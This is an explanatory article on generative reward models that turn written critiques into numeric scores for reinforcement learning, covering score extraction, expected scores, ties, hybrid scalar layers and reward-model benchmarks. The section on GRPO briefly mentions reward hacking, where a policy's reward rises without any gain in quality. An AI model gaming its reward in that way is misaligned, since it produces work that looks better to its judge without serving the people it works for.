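# Generative reward models that score language model responses with numbers

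## What is a generative reward model, and what are its scores for?

A generative reward model is a language model trained to judge another language model's responses. It takes in a request and a response, writes an assessment (the critique), and ends with a verdict, often a score such as 7 out of 10. Developers use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. They also use scores to pick the best of several responses or to compare models.

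Such a judge is needed for requests whose answers no program can check. A script can compare the sum of a series with the known answer, or run tests on a sorting function. But when Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, he got two passable poems, and no fact could settle which was better. Many chatbot requests are more like the poem than the sum. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such tasks by three traits: no automatic check of overall quality exists, the response has to meet several requirements at once, and many different responses would be fine. Even a reference answer is of limited help, since a good poem need not resemble it.

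In training, developers tend to use automatic verification for tasks with definite answers and a generative reward model for open-ended ones. The technical reports on two models from early 2026, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), both describe this split.

### Learning a score from comparisons

The older kind of judge is the scalar reward model, which returns a number and no text. It is trained on preference pairs. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is labeled "chosen", while the other is labeled "rejected". The annotator doesn't score either response. To build the reward model, developers take a language model, replace the output layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that returns a single number, and train the model to score the chosen response in each pair higher than the rejected one.

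The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the chosen response has score $r_c$ and the rejected one $r_r$, then the probability that a judge prefers the chosen one is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

With scores of 2 and 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all the pairs. This penalty is 0.31 for this pair. If the model had scored the two the wrong way round, the probability would have been 0.27 and the penalty 1.31, so training would have adjusted the model much more strongly.

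The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. Lambert points out that adding any constant to every score changes nothing. A score of 2 from a scalar reward model therefore has meaning only relative to other scores. For example, a response that scores 2 should beat one that scores 1 nearly three times in four.

A scalar reward model also outputs a score without an explanation, and the score is the same every time the model runs on the same response. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this lack of variation as a real limitation, because using more compute during scoring does not improve the score.

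### Judges that write

An LLM judge is a general-purpose model with a judging prompt and no special training, so any capable language model can be one. The prompt from MT-Bench, a 2023 test of chat models, is typical. It contains the user's question and two answers, with instructions to be impartial, ignore the answers' order and length, give a short explanation, and end with a fixed code for "first", "second" or "tie".

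A generative reward model is trained to do the same job. The term is used loosely, and Lambert treats generative reward modelling and LLM judging under one heading. In the simplest version, as in *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025), the model reads a prompt with two responses and answers with the letter A or B. Training raises the probability of the correct letter, which is ordinary next-word prediction with preference pairs as the text.

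The fuller version writes its critique first. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, state it exactly. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the model generates a critique $c$ and then a score $s$, with probability

$$p(c, s \mid x, y) = p(c \mid x, y)\; p(s \mid x, y, c)$$

In the second factor, the score depends on the critique as well as on the response, so the model may give the same goldfish poem a different score if it writes a different critique. This makes the score noisier than a scalar model's, but it also means that several samples contain more information than one, and a developer can combine them. DeepSeek-GRM, the model that Liu and colleagues trained, writes its score in the critique as a whole number from 1 to 10, and a program extracts it.

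Generating text does not clearly make a reward model more accurate. Wang, Gan and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative model on the same comparisons. The scalar model was more accurate on held-out examples from the same collection, and the generative model was more accurate on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs from elsewhere. They suspect that the scalar model overfits, and they call the result preliminary. Lambert writes that generative reward models tend to trail existing reward models on such tests. These claims can both be true, because Wang, Gan and colleagues compared models with matched training data, while Lambert was describing the models that people had actually built.

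### One response, two, or the whole set

A judge can evaluate responses in three ways. Pointwise judging scores each response separately. Pairwise judging compares two responses and picks the better one. Listwise judging scores or ranks a whole set of responses together.

Scoring responses individually is useful mainly because it takes fewer judgements than comparing every pair when there are many responses, although comparisons are the natural form for preference data. Among $n$ responses there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 judgements, while scoring each response takes 100. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on judging generated images, makes the same calculation and adds that a careful developer shows each pair in both orders to check that the verdict does not depend on which response came first. This doubles the number of comparisons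 to 9,900.

A generative reward model may write a critique for each judgement, and reinforcement learning needs judgements at every step. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a training run that sampled 64 responses for each of about 144,000 questions. In one pass over those questions, scoring each response individually would take about 9.2 million judgements, while comparing every pair of responses to the same question would take about 290 million.

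Some methods avoid comparing every pair of responses. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes picking one response at random as a pivot and comparing each of the others with it in both orders, which takes 198 judgements for 100 responses. However, every reward then depends on which response was the pivot. Another option is a tournament. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) reports 21 judge calls per query, against 28 for all pairs, which shortened training from 89 hours to 68. Pairwise verdicts also need not be transitive, as *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out. A judge may prefer one poem to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, so someone has to decide how to rank them.

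Listwise judging avoids comparing many pairs of responses, but Song and colleagues object that a response's score can change when the other responses in the set change. The same poem might get a 7 among weak poems and a 5 among strong ones.

Single scores may still be worse than comparisons, as some evidence suggests. For *RRC*, Wang and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same preference data, starting both from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The generative model was clearly better at predicting which of two responses people preferred, but most of that lead disappeared when the two models supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. When the researchers instead used the generative model only to rank the sampled responses, and rewarded each response by its rank, the trained model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, rose from 35.8% to 41.3%. *RankBuffer*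 (2026) likewise reports that rewards from rankings beat every pointwise baseline on four open-ended benchmarks.

The *RRC* result is narrower than it looks, though, because the single score in that experiment was the probability that the model would prefer a response to a fixed reference response, so it still relied on a comparison. Song and colleagues instead trained a model to write a score for one response alone. They report that, contrary to the *RRC* result, policies trained with this model did better than policies trained with pairwise judges, and used much less compute. The compute advantage seems solid, but whether pointwise scores produce better policies is still open and probably depends on how the pointwise model learned to score.

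### Choosing the best response, and training on the scores

The simpler use is best-of-N selection. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If four poems score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first. The language model does not change. As long as the best poem scores highest, it doesn't matter if the reward model scores all four much too high or puts the other three in the wrong order.

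Reinforcement learning asks more of the numbers. The language model under training, the policy, writes responses, and an algorithm adjusts it according to their rewards. A common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. An earlier method, PPO, trains a second model, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops this second model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, each of them a rollout, and takes the group's average reward as the expectation. The adjustment for response $i$, its advantage, is

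$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four goldfish poems and the reward model scores them 8, 6, 5 and 5. The mean is 6, so the scores differ from it by +2, 0, −1 and −1. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, about 1.22, gives advantages of +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. GRPO assigns each poem's advantage to every token (roughly, every word or piece of a word) in that poem. The update then makes the words of the first poem more likely and those of the last two less likely, while the second poem has no effect in either direction. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability very far in one update, and a penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from. Then the policy writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

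Because the formula subtracts the mean, a harsher judge that lowered all four poems' scores by the same amount, to 5, 3, 2 and 2, would produce exactly the same update. If all four poems get a 7, every difference from the mean is zero and the policy learns nothing about quality from that prompt. Such ties are a real risk with a scale of ten whole numbers.

Small differences in score, however, can produce large advantages. Scores of 8, 7, 7 and 7 give the first poem an advantage of +1.73, slightly more than it got when it led the next best by two points. Lambert describes this effect of dividing by the standard deviation, and a variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division because of it. The effect is a problem for a generative reward model because, if the extra point came from a chance turn of phrase in the critique, it still changes the policy at full strength. A wrong score in best-of-N selection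 results in one poor answer, but reinforcement learning keeps moving the policy towards whatever the judge favours, including its errors. This can end in reward hacking, where the reward rises and the quality does not.

### Where the idea came from

Learned rewards are older than chatbots. In an early system called TAMER, people scored an agent's actions and the agent learned a model of their scores. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues made the task easier by asking people to watch pairs of short clips of Atari play and say which was better. By 2019 researchers were applying the method to language models, and OpenAI later used it to train InstructGPT to follow instructions, and then to train ChatGPT.

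Human comparisons are expensive, so developers soon looked for cheaper alternatives. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) used a language model to give feedback based on written principles. In 2023, MT-Bench made the prompted LLM judge a standard tool for evaluation, and many developers began using such judges to produce preference data as well.

Another line of work began in mathematics. In 2021 the researchers who created GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, trained "verifiers" to predict whether a solution was correct, using a language model with a small scalar output. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues, in *Generative Verifiers*, dropped the scalar output and treated reward modelling as next-token prediction. Wang and colleagues, in *RRC*, describe this method's score as the probability the model gives to one designated word.

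Training methods then changed quickly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) traces them from prompting, through training on example judgements and on preference pairs, to reinforcement learning of the judge. DeepSeek has also trained models using their own judgements. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a general model that gave itself feedback on open-ended questions, with several votes per question. Taking six votes instead of one raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 87.0% to 89.6%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a model jointly to evaluate responses and to write them, and reports that a small, varied set of human annotations is enough.

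## How does a written judgement become a number?

A generative reward model produces text, but reinforcement learning needs a number for every response. Developers get that number in four main ways. The model can write a score, which a program then extracts from the text. A program can instead average all the scores the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. The program can also use the probability of a single label, such as "yes", as the score. Or a scalar output layer can compute a score from the model's written critique. Depending on the method, the same judgement can become a coarse reward, a fine one, or one that is almost always close to 0 or 1.

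### Writing the score out

In the simplest method, the model writes its score in a place specified by the prompt, and a program reads it from there. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) prompts the model for a rubric, an evaluation of each response, and then a score from 0.0 to 10.0 between two tags. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) prompts for a whole number from 0 to 9.

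This only works if the model follows the required format. Liu, Yu and colleagues first trained their judges to imitate a stronger model, and at that stage 5–10% of outputs were malformed, for example because the text repeated itself or never stopped. Reinforcement learning brought the rate below 1%. Another option is constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as its judge, reports that this made every score readable, but that the scores were round numbers.

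A written score is the easiest kind to inspect, since anyone can read the number and the critique above it. It also works with a commercial model that returns only text. Extracting the number takes almost no compute, and nearly all of the compute goes into generating the critique. Liu, Yu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 just to run the judges that wrote critiques. However, written scores are too coarse to capture small differences in quality between responses.

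### Ties and coarse scales

Two responses tie when they get the same score. Song and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model, which writes its score on a bounded scale, gave tied scores to 8.2% of benchmark pairs on average. They counted each tie as half a correct answer, which is the average result of guessing at random.

Ties can be much more common within a group of sampled responses, which often resemble each other. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of eight responses, six with a reward of 0.8, one with 0.6 and one with 0. Fifteen of the 28 pairs are tied. GRPO would give the six top responses the same advantage, about +0.47, even if one was clearly the best.

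When an LLM judge gives two responses the same score, the probabilities it assigned to the possible scores often still favour the better response. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had two LLM judges score responses from 1 to 9 without a critique. The most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and on 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. In these ties, the probabilities favoured the better response about 70% of the time.

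A finer scale may not prevent ties, because a judge may not use the extra levels. With 99 levels instead of 9, GPT-4o's tie rate rose slightly, to 20%, while Llama's fell to 24%. The judges probably kept using the same few numbers. Lee and colleagues' prompt forbids ties and suggests separating close responses with scores like 7.9 and 8.1. This produces an order, but if all the responses in a group are close, GRPO will scale up a gap of 0.2 that may exist only because the prompt forbade ties.

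Experiments that train policies give conflicting results on how fine the scale should be. Zhang, Li and colleagues had judges check medical and scientific answers against a rubric, either marking each criterion true or false or rating it from 0 to 10. The ratings reduced ties in all eight settings, and the policies trained on them did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger of the two judges. The ratings were not more accurate, though, since the stronger judge's ratings agreed with the majority verdict of three larger models less often than its true-or-false marks did. The gain therefore seems to have come from the finer rewards, and perhaps from the ratings varying less when the judge repeated them.

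*CoRPO* (2025) reports the opposite. Replacing a scale of 0 to 10 with four values (−2, −1, 1 and 2) raised the average result over 16 samples from 0.37 to 0.56 on tasks like those used in training. *CoRPO* attributes this to the finer scale giving small amounts of partial credit, which weakened the training signal. An extra level on the scale helps only if the judge can tell apart the responses it separates, and otherwise mostly adds noise.

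### The expected score

Just before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The written score shows only one of these tokens, usually the most likely. The expected score uses all of them:

$$\hat{s} = \sum_{k} k \, p(k)$$

Here $k$ runs over the possible scores, and $p(k)$ is the probability of score $k$, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the scores add up to 1.

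Suppose the model gives two goldfish poems the following probabilities.

| | 6 | 7 | 8 | Written score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First poem | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 7 | 7.1 |
| Second poem | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 7 | 6.9 |

For the first poem, the sum is 6 × 0.2 + 7 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.3 = 7.1. The most likely score for both poems is 7, so their written scores tie, but the first poem has the higher expected score. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes this argument in general form and treats the information lost by keeping only the most likely score as a main cause of inconsistent judgements.

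There is also a mathematical reason to use the mean. If the true score $y$ is uncertain and has mean $\mu$, then the expected squared error of any guess $a$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[(a-y)^2] = \text{Var}(y) + (a-\mu)^2$$

The first term doesn't depend on the guess, and the second is zero only when the guess is the mean. When opinions are split, the most likely score can be far from the mean. If the probabilities are 0.4 for a score of 9, 0.3 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 3, the most likely score is 9 but the mean is 5.7. Guessing 9 gives an expected squared error of 18.3, against 7.4 for guessing 5.7. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *REAL* that the mean is also the best guess for Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Researchers often use this measure to grade judges.

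However, the proof is about the true mean, which a model's expected score equals only if the model's probabilities are right. Ordinary language-model training doesn't guarantee this for scores. Some developers therefore train the expected score directly against known scores, as *REAL* does.

Even without such training, the expected score is usually more accurate than the most likely score. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the two across several models, benchmarks and ways of judging, and the expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When judges scored single responses without a critique, using the expected score raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty about low scores added a further 0.4 and 0.6 points. Liu, Yu and colleagues also used the expected score as the reward when they trained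 policies, because it separates responses better than a whole number can.

The extra computation is negligible because the model has already calculated the probabilities. However, developers need access to those probabilities, which some commercial services limit. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a service that returns only the 20 most likely tokens, which could leave out some scores on a 100-point scale. The resulting score is also somewhat harder to interpret than a written one. A critique that ends in "7" may come with a reward of 6.9, with nothing in the text to explain the difference.

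The formula also assumes that each score is a single token. The judge in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* scored text from 0 to 100 but wrote each number one digit at a time. A program that used only the first token would have read 85 as 8. Every coherence score would have fallen below the study's minimum, and the program would have rejected every response without reporting an error. The researchers found the problem in a check before they scored anything. A scale from 0 to 9, which both *REAL* and Liu, Yu and colleagues use, avoids it.

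### The probability of a label

Instead of a score, a developer can ask a yes-or-no question and use the probability of "yes" as the number. Because a model can spell the same answer in several ways, *Auditing the Judge* adds up the spellings and ignores everything else:

$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{q(\text{all forms of yes})}{q(\text{all forms of yes}) + q(\text{all forms of no})}$$

Here $q$ is the model's probability for the next token. If "Yes" has probability 0.6, "yes" 0.1, "No" 0.2 and all other tokens 0.1, the result is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If we used only the written answer, every response with a result above one half would count as a "yes" and tie.

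*Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2025) combines a written critique with a score read from a token probability. The model first writes its critique of a response. A program then adds the question "Is this response good?" and reads the probability that the next token is "Yes". The model doesn't write the score, so it can't get the format wrong. Reading the probability takes one pass over existing text, which takes little compute compared with writing the critique.

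Feng and colleagues turn two such probabilities into a preference by dividing the first by their sum. If the first poem gets 0.8 and the second gets 0.4, the probability that the first is better is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithm of each probability as the score, so a generative model can use the same mathematics as a scalar one.

The reference-based scores in the *RRC* experiment were label probabilities too. Wang and colleagues used the policy's own most likely response to each prompt as the reference. With a sampled response $o$ as response A and the reference as response B, the reward was the probability of the letter A:

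$$r(x, o) = p(\text{A} \mid x, o, o_{\text{ref}})$$

Comparing each response with a reference takes one judgement per response, but how well the scores separate the responses depends on the reference. Most sampled poems will score close to 1 if the reference is a poor poem, because they beat it easily, and close to 0 if it is excellent. The policy generates the reference, so the reference changes during training, and a poem that scores 0.8 early on might score 0.5 later.

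A label probability also measures confidence in the label, which is slightly different from the quality of the response. A model asked whether a response is good may give 0.99 to both a decent poem and a brilliant one. The number is often wrong even as a measure of confidence. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) sets the standard that about 80% of responses with a reward of 0.8 should be correct, and describes judges as badly overconfident when their scores are taken from token probabilities.

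### Why the probabilities collapse after a critique

A label's probability loses most of its ability to make fine distinctions between responses when the model writes a critique first. In an appendix to *RRC*, Wang and colleagues trained a generative reward model to judge single responses by reasoning and then writing a quality label. They used the probability of the positive label as the score and examined the distribution of the scores.

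| Probability of the positive label | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 42.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 11.7% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 46.0% |

Only about one in nine responses scored in the middle 80% of the range. The rest scored near the top or bottom, so their scores were nearly as coarse as a written "good" or "bad".

The reason is that by the time the model reaches the label, the critique has usually settled it. For a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and a critique $c$, the overall probability of "yes" is an average over all the critiques that the model might write:

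$$p(\text{yes} \mid x, y) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x, y)\; p(\text{yes} \mid x, y, c)$$

Suppose that half of the possible critiques of a goldfish poem praise its rhythm and lead to "yes" with probability 0.98, while the other half criticize its rhymes and lead to "yes" with probability 0.02. The overall probability of "yes" is 0.5, which is reasonable for a borderline poem. But the model writes only one critique, so the program reads either 0.98 or 0.02. Neither number reflects the uncertainty about which critique the model would write. Averaging over several critiques would recover some of that uncertainty, but would take several times as much computation.

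*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes the same effect in judges that choose between four verdicts. The paper checked the probabilities of the alternatives at the token where the verdict began, to see whether a rejected verdict had been a close second. These probabilities were uninformative because the judge had already reached its verdict in the preceding reasoning, and the verdict token only copied it.

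Expected scores have the same problem to a lesser degree. When Wang, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o explain its judgement before scoring a response, the standard deviation of its score probabilities on RewardBench fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on a 9-point scale. The expected score's accuracy advantage over the most likely score shrank from 4.0 percentage points to 2.3, and for Llama-3.1-8B from 7.1 to 3.1. With explanations, GPT-4o's most likely score became slightly more accurate and its expected score slightly less accurate. These were general-purpose models writing short explanations, so the results could differ for a model trained to write useful critiques.

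Probabilities can also collapse onto one grade for reasons other than critiques. *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (2024), an early test of expected scores on 1,600 article summaries, found that a model choosing a grade from A to E put nearly 100% of the probability on one letter. Its remedy was to raise the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities, from the usual 1 to 10. At that temperature, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 become about 0.61 and 0.39. This makes small differences easier to see without changing which answer is more likely, but the resulting numbers are no longer the model's own estimates.

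A developer can also drop the critique, though this loses the explanation and whatever accuracy the reasoning added. When Wang and colleagues tried this for *RRC*, the trained policy's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 31.4% to 32.4% with the smaller reward model and fell from 35.8% to 35.1% with the larger one.

The model can also give its verdict first and write the critique afterwards. In the rubric experiments of Zhang, Li and colleagues, this order produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, with the clearest advantage for the weaker judge. They suggest that a poor critique can mislead the verdict that follows it. Neither order consistently reduced ties. Their judges wrote "true" or "false", so the experiments didn't test whether the order preserves label probabilities. A critique written second is less useful to a reader because it can't have influenced the verdict it explains.

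### A scalar layer that reads the critique

The fourth method keeps the critique but takes the score from a scalar output layer, like the one in a scalar reward model. The layer can return any real number, so exact ties are very unlikely, and its score can depend on the whole critique.

Lee and colleagues trace how these hybrids developed. In an early version, a stronger model wrote critiques and a scalar reward model took them as input along with the response. Later versions trained one system to write critiques and to score, first by imitating a stronger model's critiques and then by imitating a filtered selection of its own. In each case the training critiques were fixed in advance, so as the model changed, it began to write critiques unlike those its scalar layer had been trained on. The training also didn't check whether a critique helped the layer score correctly.

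Their own method, LatentRM, trains the critique for that purpose. It has two parts, both starting from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The generator reads a prompt with all its candidate responses and writes a rubric, along with an evaluation and a score for each response. The second part, a copy of the model with a scalar output layer, reads everything the generator wrote. It computes its own score for each response from its internal state just before the generator's written score begins, so the written score for that response can't directly affect the computed score.

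The training data contain rankings of responses but no critiques. LatentRM treats the critique $z$ as a latent variable, meaning something unobserved that lies between the input $x$ and the known ranking $y$. The scores become the probability of a ranking through the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two responses:

$$p(y \mid x, z) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_{y_i}}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k} e^{s_{y_j}}}$$

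Here $s_{y_i}$ is the score of the response in position $i$ of the ranking. The formula treats the ranking as a series of choices, first of the best response, then of the best of those remaining, and so on. If three poems have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first wins with probability 0.67 and the second then beats the third with probability 0.73, so the probability of this order is about 0.49.

Ideally, training would maximise the probability of the correct ranking averaged over every critique the generator might write. That average is impractical to optimise directly. The standard solution adds another model that writes critiques after seeing the correct ranking, but Lee and colleagues object that it could learn to invent justifications for any label. They maximise a simpler quantity instead, which is never larger than the logarithm of the ideal average:

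$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

Taking the logarithm before averaging makes bad critiques lower the result more than they would if the averaging came first. If one critique leads to a probability of 0.9 for the correct ranking and another to 0.1, the logarithm of the average probability is −0.69, but the average of the two logarithms is −1.20. The generator therefore does best when its critiques are reliably useful.

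At each training step, the generator writes eight critiques per prompt. The scalar part learns from them by supervised training, which raises the probability it gives to the correct ranking. The generator is trained by reinforcement learning, and its reward for a critique is the logarithm of the probability that the scalar part gives to the correct ranking given that critique. Critiques whose reward is above the average of the eight become more likely. The generator gets no reward for writing accurate scores itself.

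Lee and colleagues trained LatentRM and three alternatives from the same base model, using about 43,000 examples that remained after they filtered out misleading data. They tested all four, and the generative model before this training, on 4,799 held-out examples. The measure was Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and −1 when they disagree on every pair. They also measured accuracy on two outside benchmarks. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model's scores reflect subtle errors and not style, and PPE Correctness is a set of difficult questions with definite answers.

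| Model | Kendall's tau | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, before reinforcement learning | 0.497 | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Generative, written scores | 0.588 | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| Scalar, no critique | 0.673 | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Hybrid with separate objectives | 0.706 | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8% | 72.1% |

The strongest evidence is for hybrids in general. Both hybrids clearly beat the generative model in rank correlation, although all three write the same kind of critique. The hybrid with separate objectives trains its generator on the same reward as the generative model, the rank correlation of its written scores, so the improvement comes from having a scalar layer produce the final number. The comparison with the scalar model is harder to interpret, because that model was given one response at a time while the others were given all the candidates together.

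The case for LatentRM's own objective is weaker. LatentRM beat the other hybrid by only 0.006 in rank correlation, and each result comes from a single training run. It also did worse than the plain scalar model on safety data (a tau of 0.850 against 0.929) and on the instruction-following part of PPE (55.4% against 64.1%). In its favour, when the generator's written scores ranked the responses wrongly, LatentRM's scalar layer often recovered the right order, and did so more often than the other hybrid's.

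Lee and colleagues also used the reward models to train policies for 100 steps, then had a stronger Qwen model compare the results, correcting for length. LatentRM's policy won 58.5% of comparisons against the scalar model's policy, 52.0% against the other hybrid's and 51.5% against the generative model's. The last figure is surprisingly close to 50%, given how much the two reward models differed in rank correlation. With about 1,000 prompts, the 1.5-point difference from 50% could easily be chance.

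A hybrid takes the most compute of the four methods, because it writes a full critique and then runs a second model over it. Its output is also easy to misread. LatentRM's critique contains a score for each response, but the reward is a different number on a different scale. When the scalar layer corrects the generator, the scores and the rewards rank the responses differently.

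## How is the accuracy of a scorer measured?

The usual test uses a set of prompts, each with two responses, one of which is known to be better. A scorer gets a pair right if it gives the better response the higher number, and its accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right. A scorer that assigned numbers at random would get about half the pairs right.

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) gives an example with three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly presents the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. The second wrongly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", and the third makes the same mistake and adds a clause. A scalar reward model scored them 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66. It correctly ranked the first answer above the second, by 0.01, but it also ranked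 the third above the first, probably because the third is longer.

### What the benchmarks contain

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark of this kind, built mostly from existing datasets. Many of its chat pairs contain one answer from a strong model and one from a weak model. A harder chat section includes answers that look good but respond to a slightly different prompt. In the safety section, the better response refuses a dangerous request, or answers a harmless one that only sounds dangerous. The reasoning section pairs correct code with buggy code, and reference solutions to math problems with wrong ones. The original overall score also includes older human-preference test sets at half weight. Song and colleagues describe only the other four sections, so two published RewardBench scores may average different sections.

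If a stronger model wrote the better response, a scorer can succeed by recognising that model's style. RM-Bench mostly avoids this by using GPT-4o to write both responses. For chat prompts, it used GPT-4o to insert factual errors into correct answers. For code and math, it sampled several solutions and kept a right one and a wrong one. Each response has three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each version of the better response with each version of the worse one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In three the styles match ("normal"), in three the better response has the more elaborate style ("easy"), and in three the worse response does ("hard"). A scorer that always preferred the more elaborate style, and guessed when the styles matched, would get 100% on easy comparisons, 50% on normal and 0% on hard. Its average would be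 50%, so the hard score is more informative than the average.

JudgeBench takes its pairs from difficult questions with checkable answers. A pairwise judge sees each pair in both orders, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). *JudgeBench* (2024) has a reward model score each response separately and treats the higher-scored response as the model's preference. These procedures can have different chance levels. If a pairwise judge has to be right in both orders, guessing at random each time succeeds on 25% of pairs.

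PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) has two parts. One uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and the other uses questions whose answers a program can check. RMB uses real users' prompts, but an LLM judge decided which responses were better, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardBench 2*. A high RMB score therefore shows that a scorer agrees with that judge, even where the judge is wrong.

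RewardBench 2 has four responses per prompt, only one of which is correct. About 70% of its prompts come from real, previously unpublished conversations. Its six domains are Factuality, Precise Instructions (such as answering without the letter "u"), Math, Safety, Focus (answering the question asked) and Ties. The domains count equally, although Ties has only 102 prompts and Focus has 495.

The Ties domain uses questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Every right answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Scores of 8 for red, 7.5 for green, 7 for blue and 4 for brown meet both conditions. Scores of 9, 7, 6 and 5.5 for the same answers meet only the first, because red and blue are 3 points apart while blue and brown are only 0.5 apart. Used as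 a reward, those scores would train a policy to prefer red over blue more strongly than blue over brown.

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge can rank about seven responses to the same instruction. Each instruction comes with a list of constraints, and the labels record which constraints each response meets. One response counts as better than another only if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more. Suppose poem A has the right length and tone, poem B has only the right length, and poem C has only the right rhyme scheme. A beats B, but A and C are not ranked against each other, even though A meets more constraints. This rule leaves out about half of the possible pairs, but it avoids having to decide which constraints matter more.

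| Benchmark | Contents | Source of the labels | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs in four main sections | Existing datasets, with human checks | 50% |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts, nine comparisons each | Inserted errors, known answers, code tests, safety rules | 50% |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | Known answers | 50% |
| PPE, human preference | 10,200 pairs | Users' votes | 50% |
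| PPE, correctness | 12,700 pairs | Known answers and automatic checks | 50% |
| RMB | Real users' prompts, in pairs and larger sets | An LLM judge | 50% for pairs |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, mostly with four responses | Different for each domain | 25%, except for Ties |
| IF-RewardBench | 842 instructions, 9,145 ordered pairs | Human annotators and some scripts | A rank correlation of 0 |

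### What a tie is worth

The treatment of ties mostly affects pointwise generative models, since scalar scores almost never tie and a pairwise judge that has to choose cannot.

Researchers use different rules for ties, where a scorer gives responses the same score. On RewardBench and RM-Bench, the better response must score strictly higher, so a tie counts as wrong. Song and colleagues give a tie half credit. For DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues shuffled the responses and then took the first one with the highest score, which breaks ties at random.

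Suppose a scorer is right on 75 of 100 pairs, wrong on 17 and tied on 8. Its accuracy is 75% if ties count as wrong and 79% if they get half credit. Breaking ties at random also gives 79% on average, but a single run could give anything from 75% to 83%. Shuffling the order of the responses in each pair is essential. If the data file always listed the better response first, a program that picked the first of two equal scores would count every tie as right, and a scorer that gave every response a 7 would get 100%.

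Song and colleagues report how often their 32-billion-parameter model tied on each benchmark. Subtracting the half credit for ties shows how much lower its accuracy would have been under the stricter rule, which gives ties no credit.

| Benchmark | Tied pairs | Accuracy with half credit | Accuracy with ties wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 5.1% | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| RewardBench | 5.0% | 87.3% | 84.8% |
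| JudgeBench | 9.0% | 74.6% | 70.1% |
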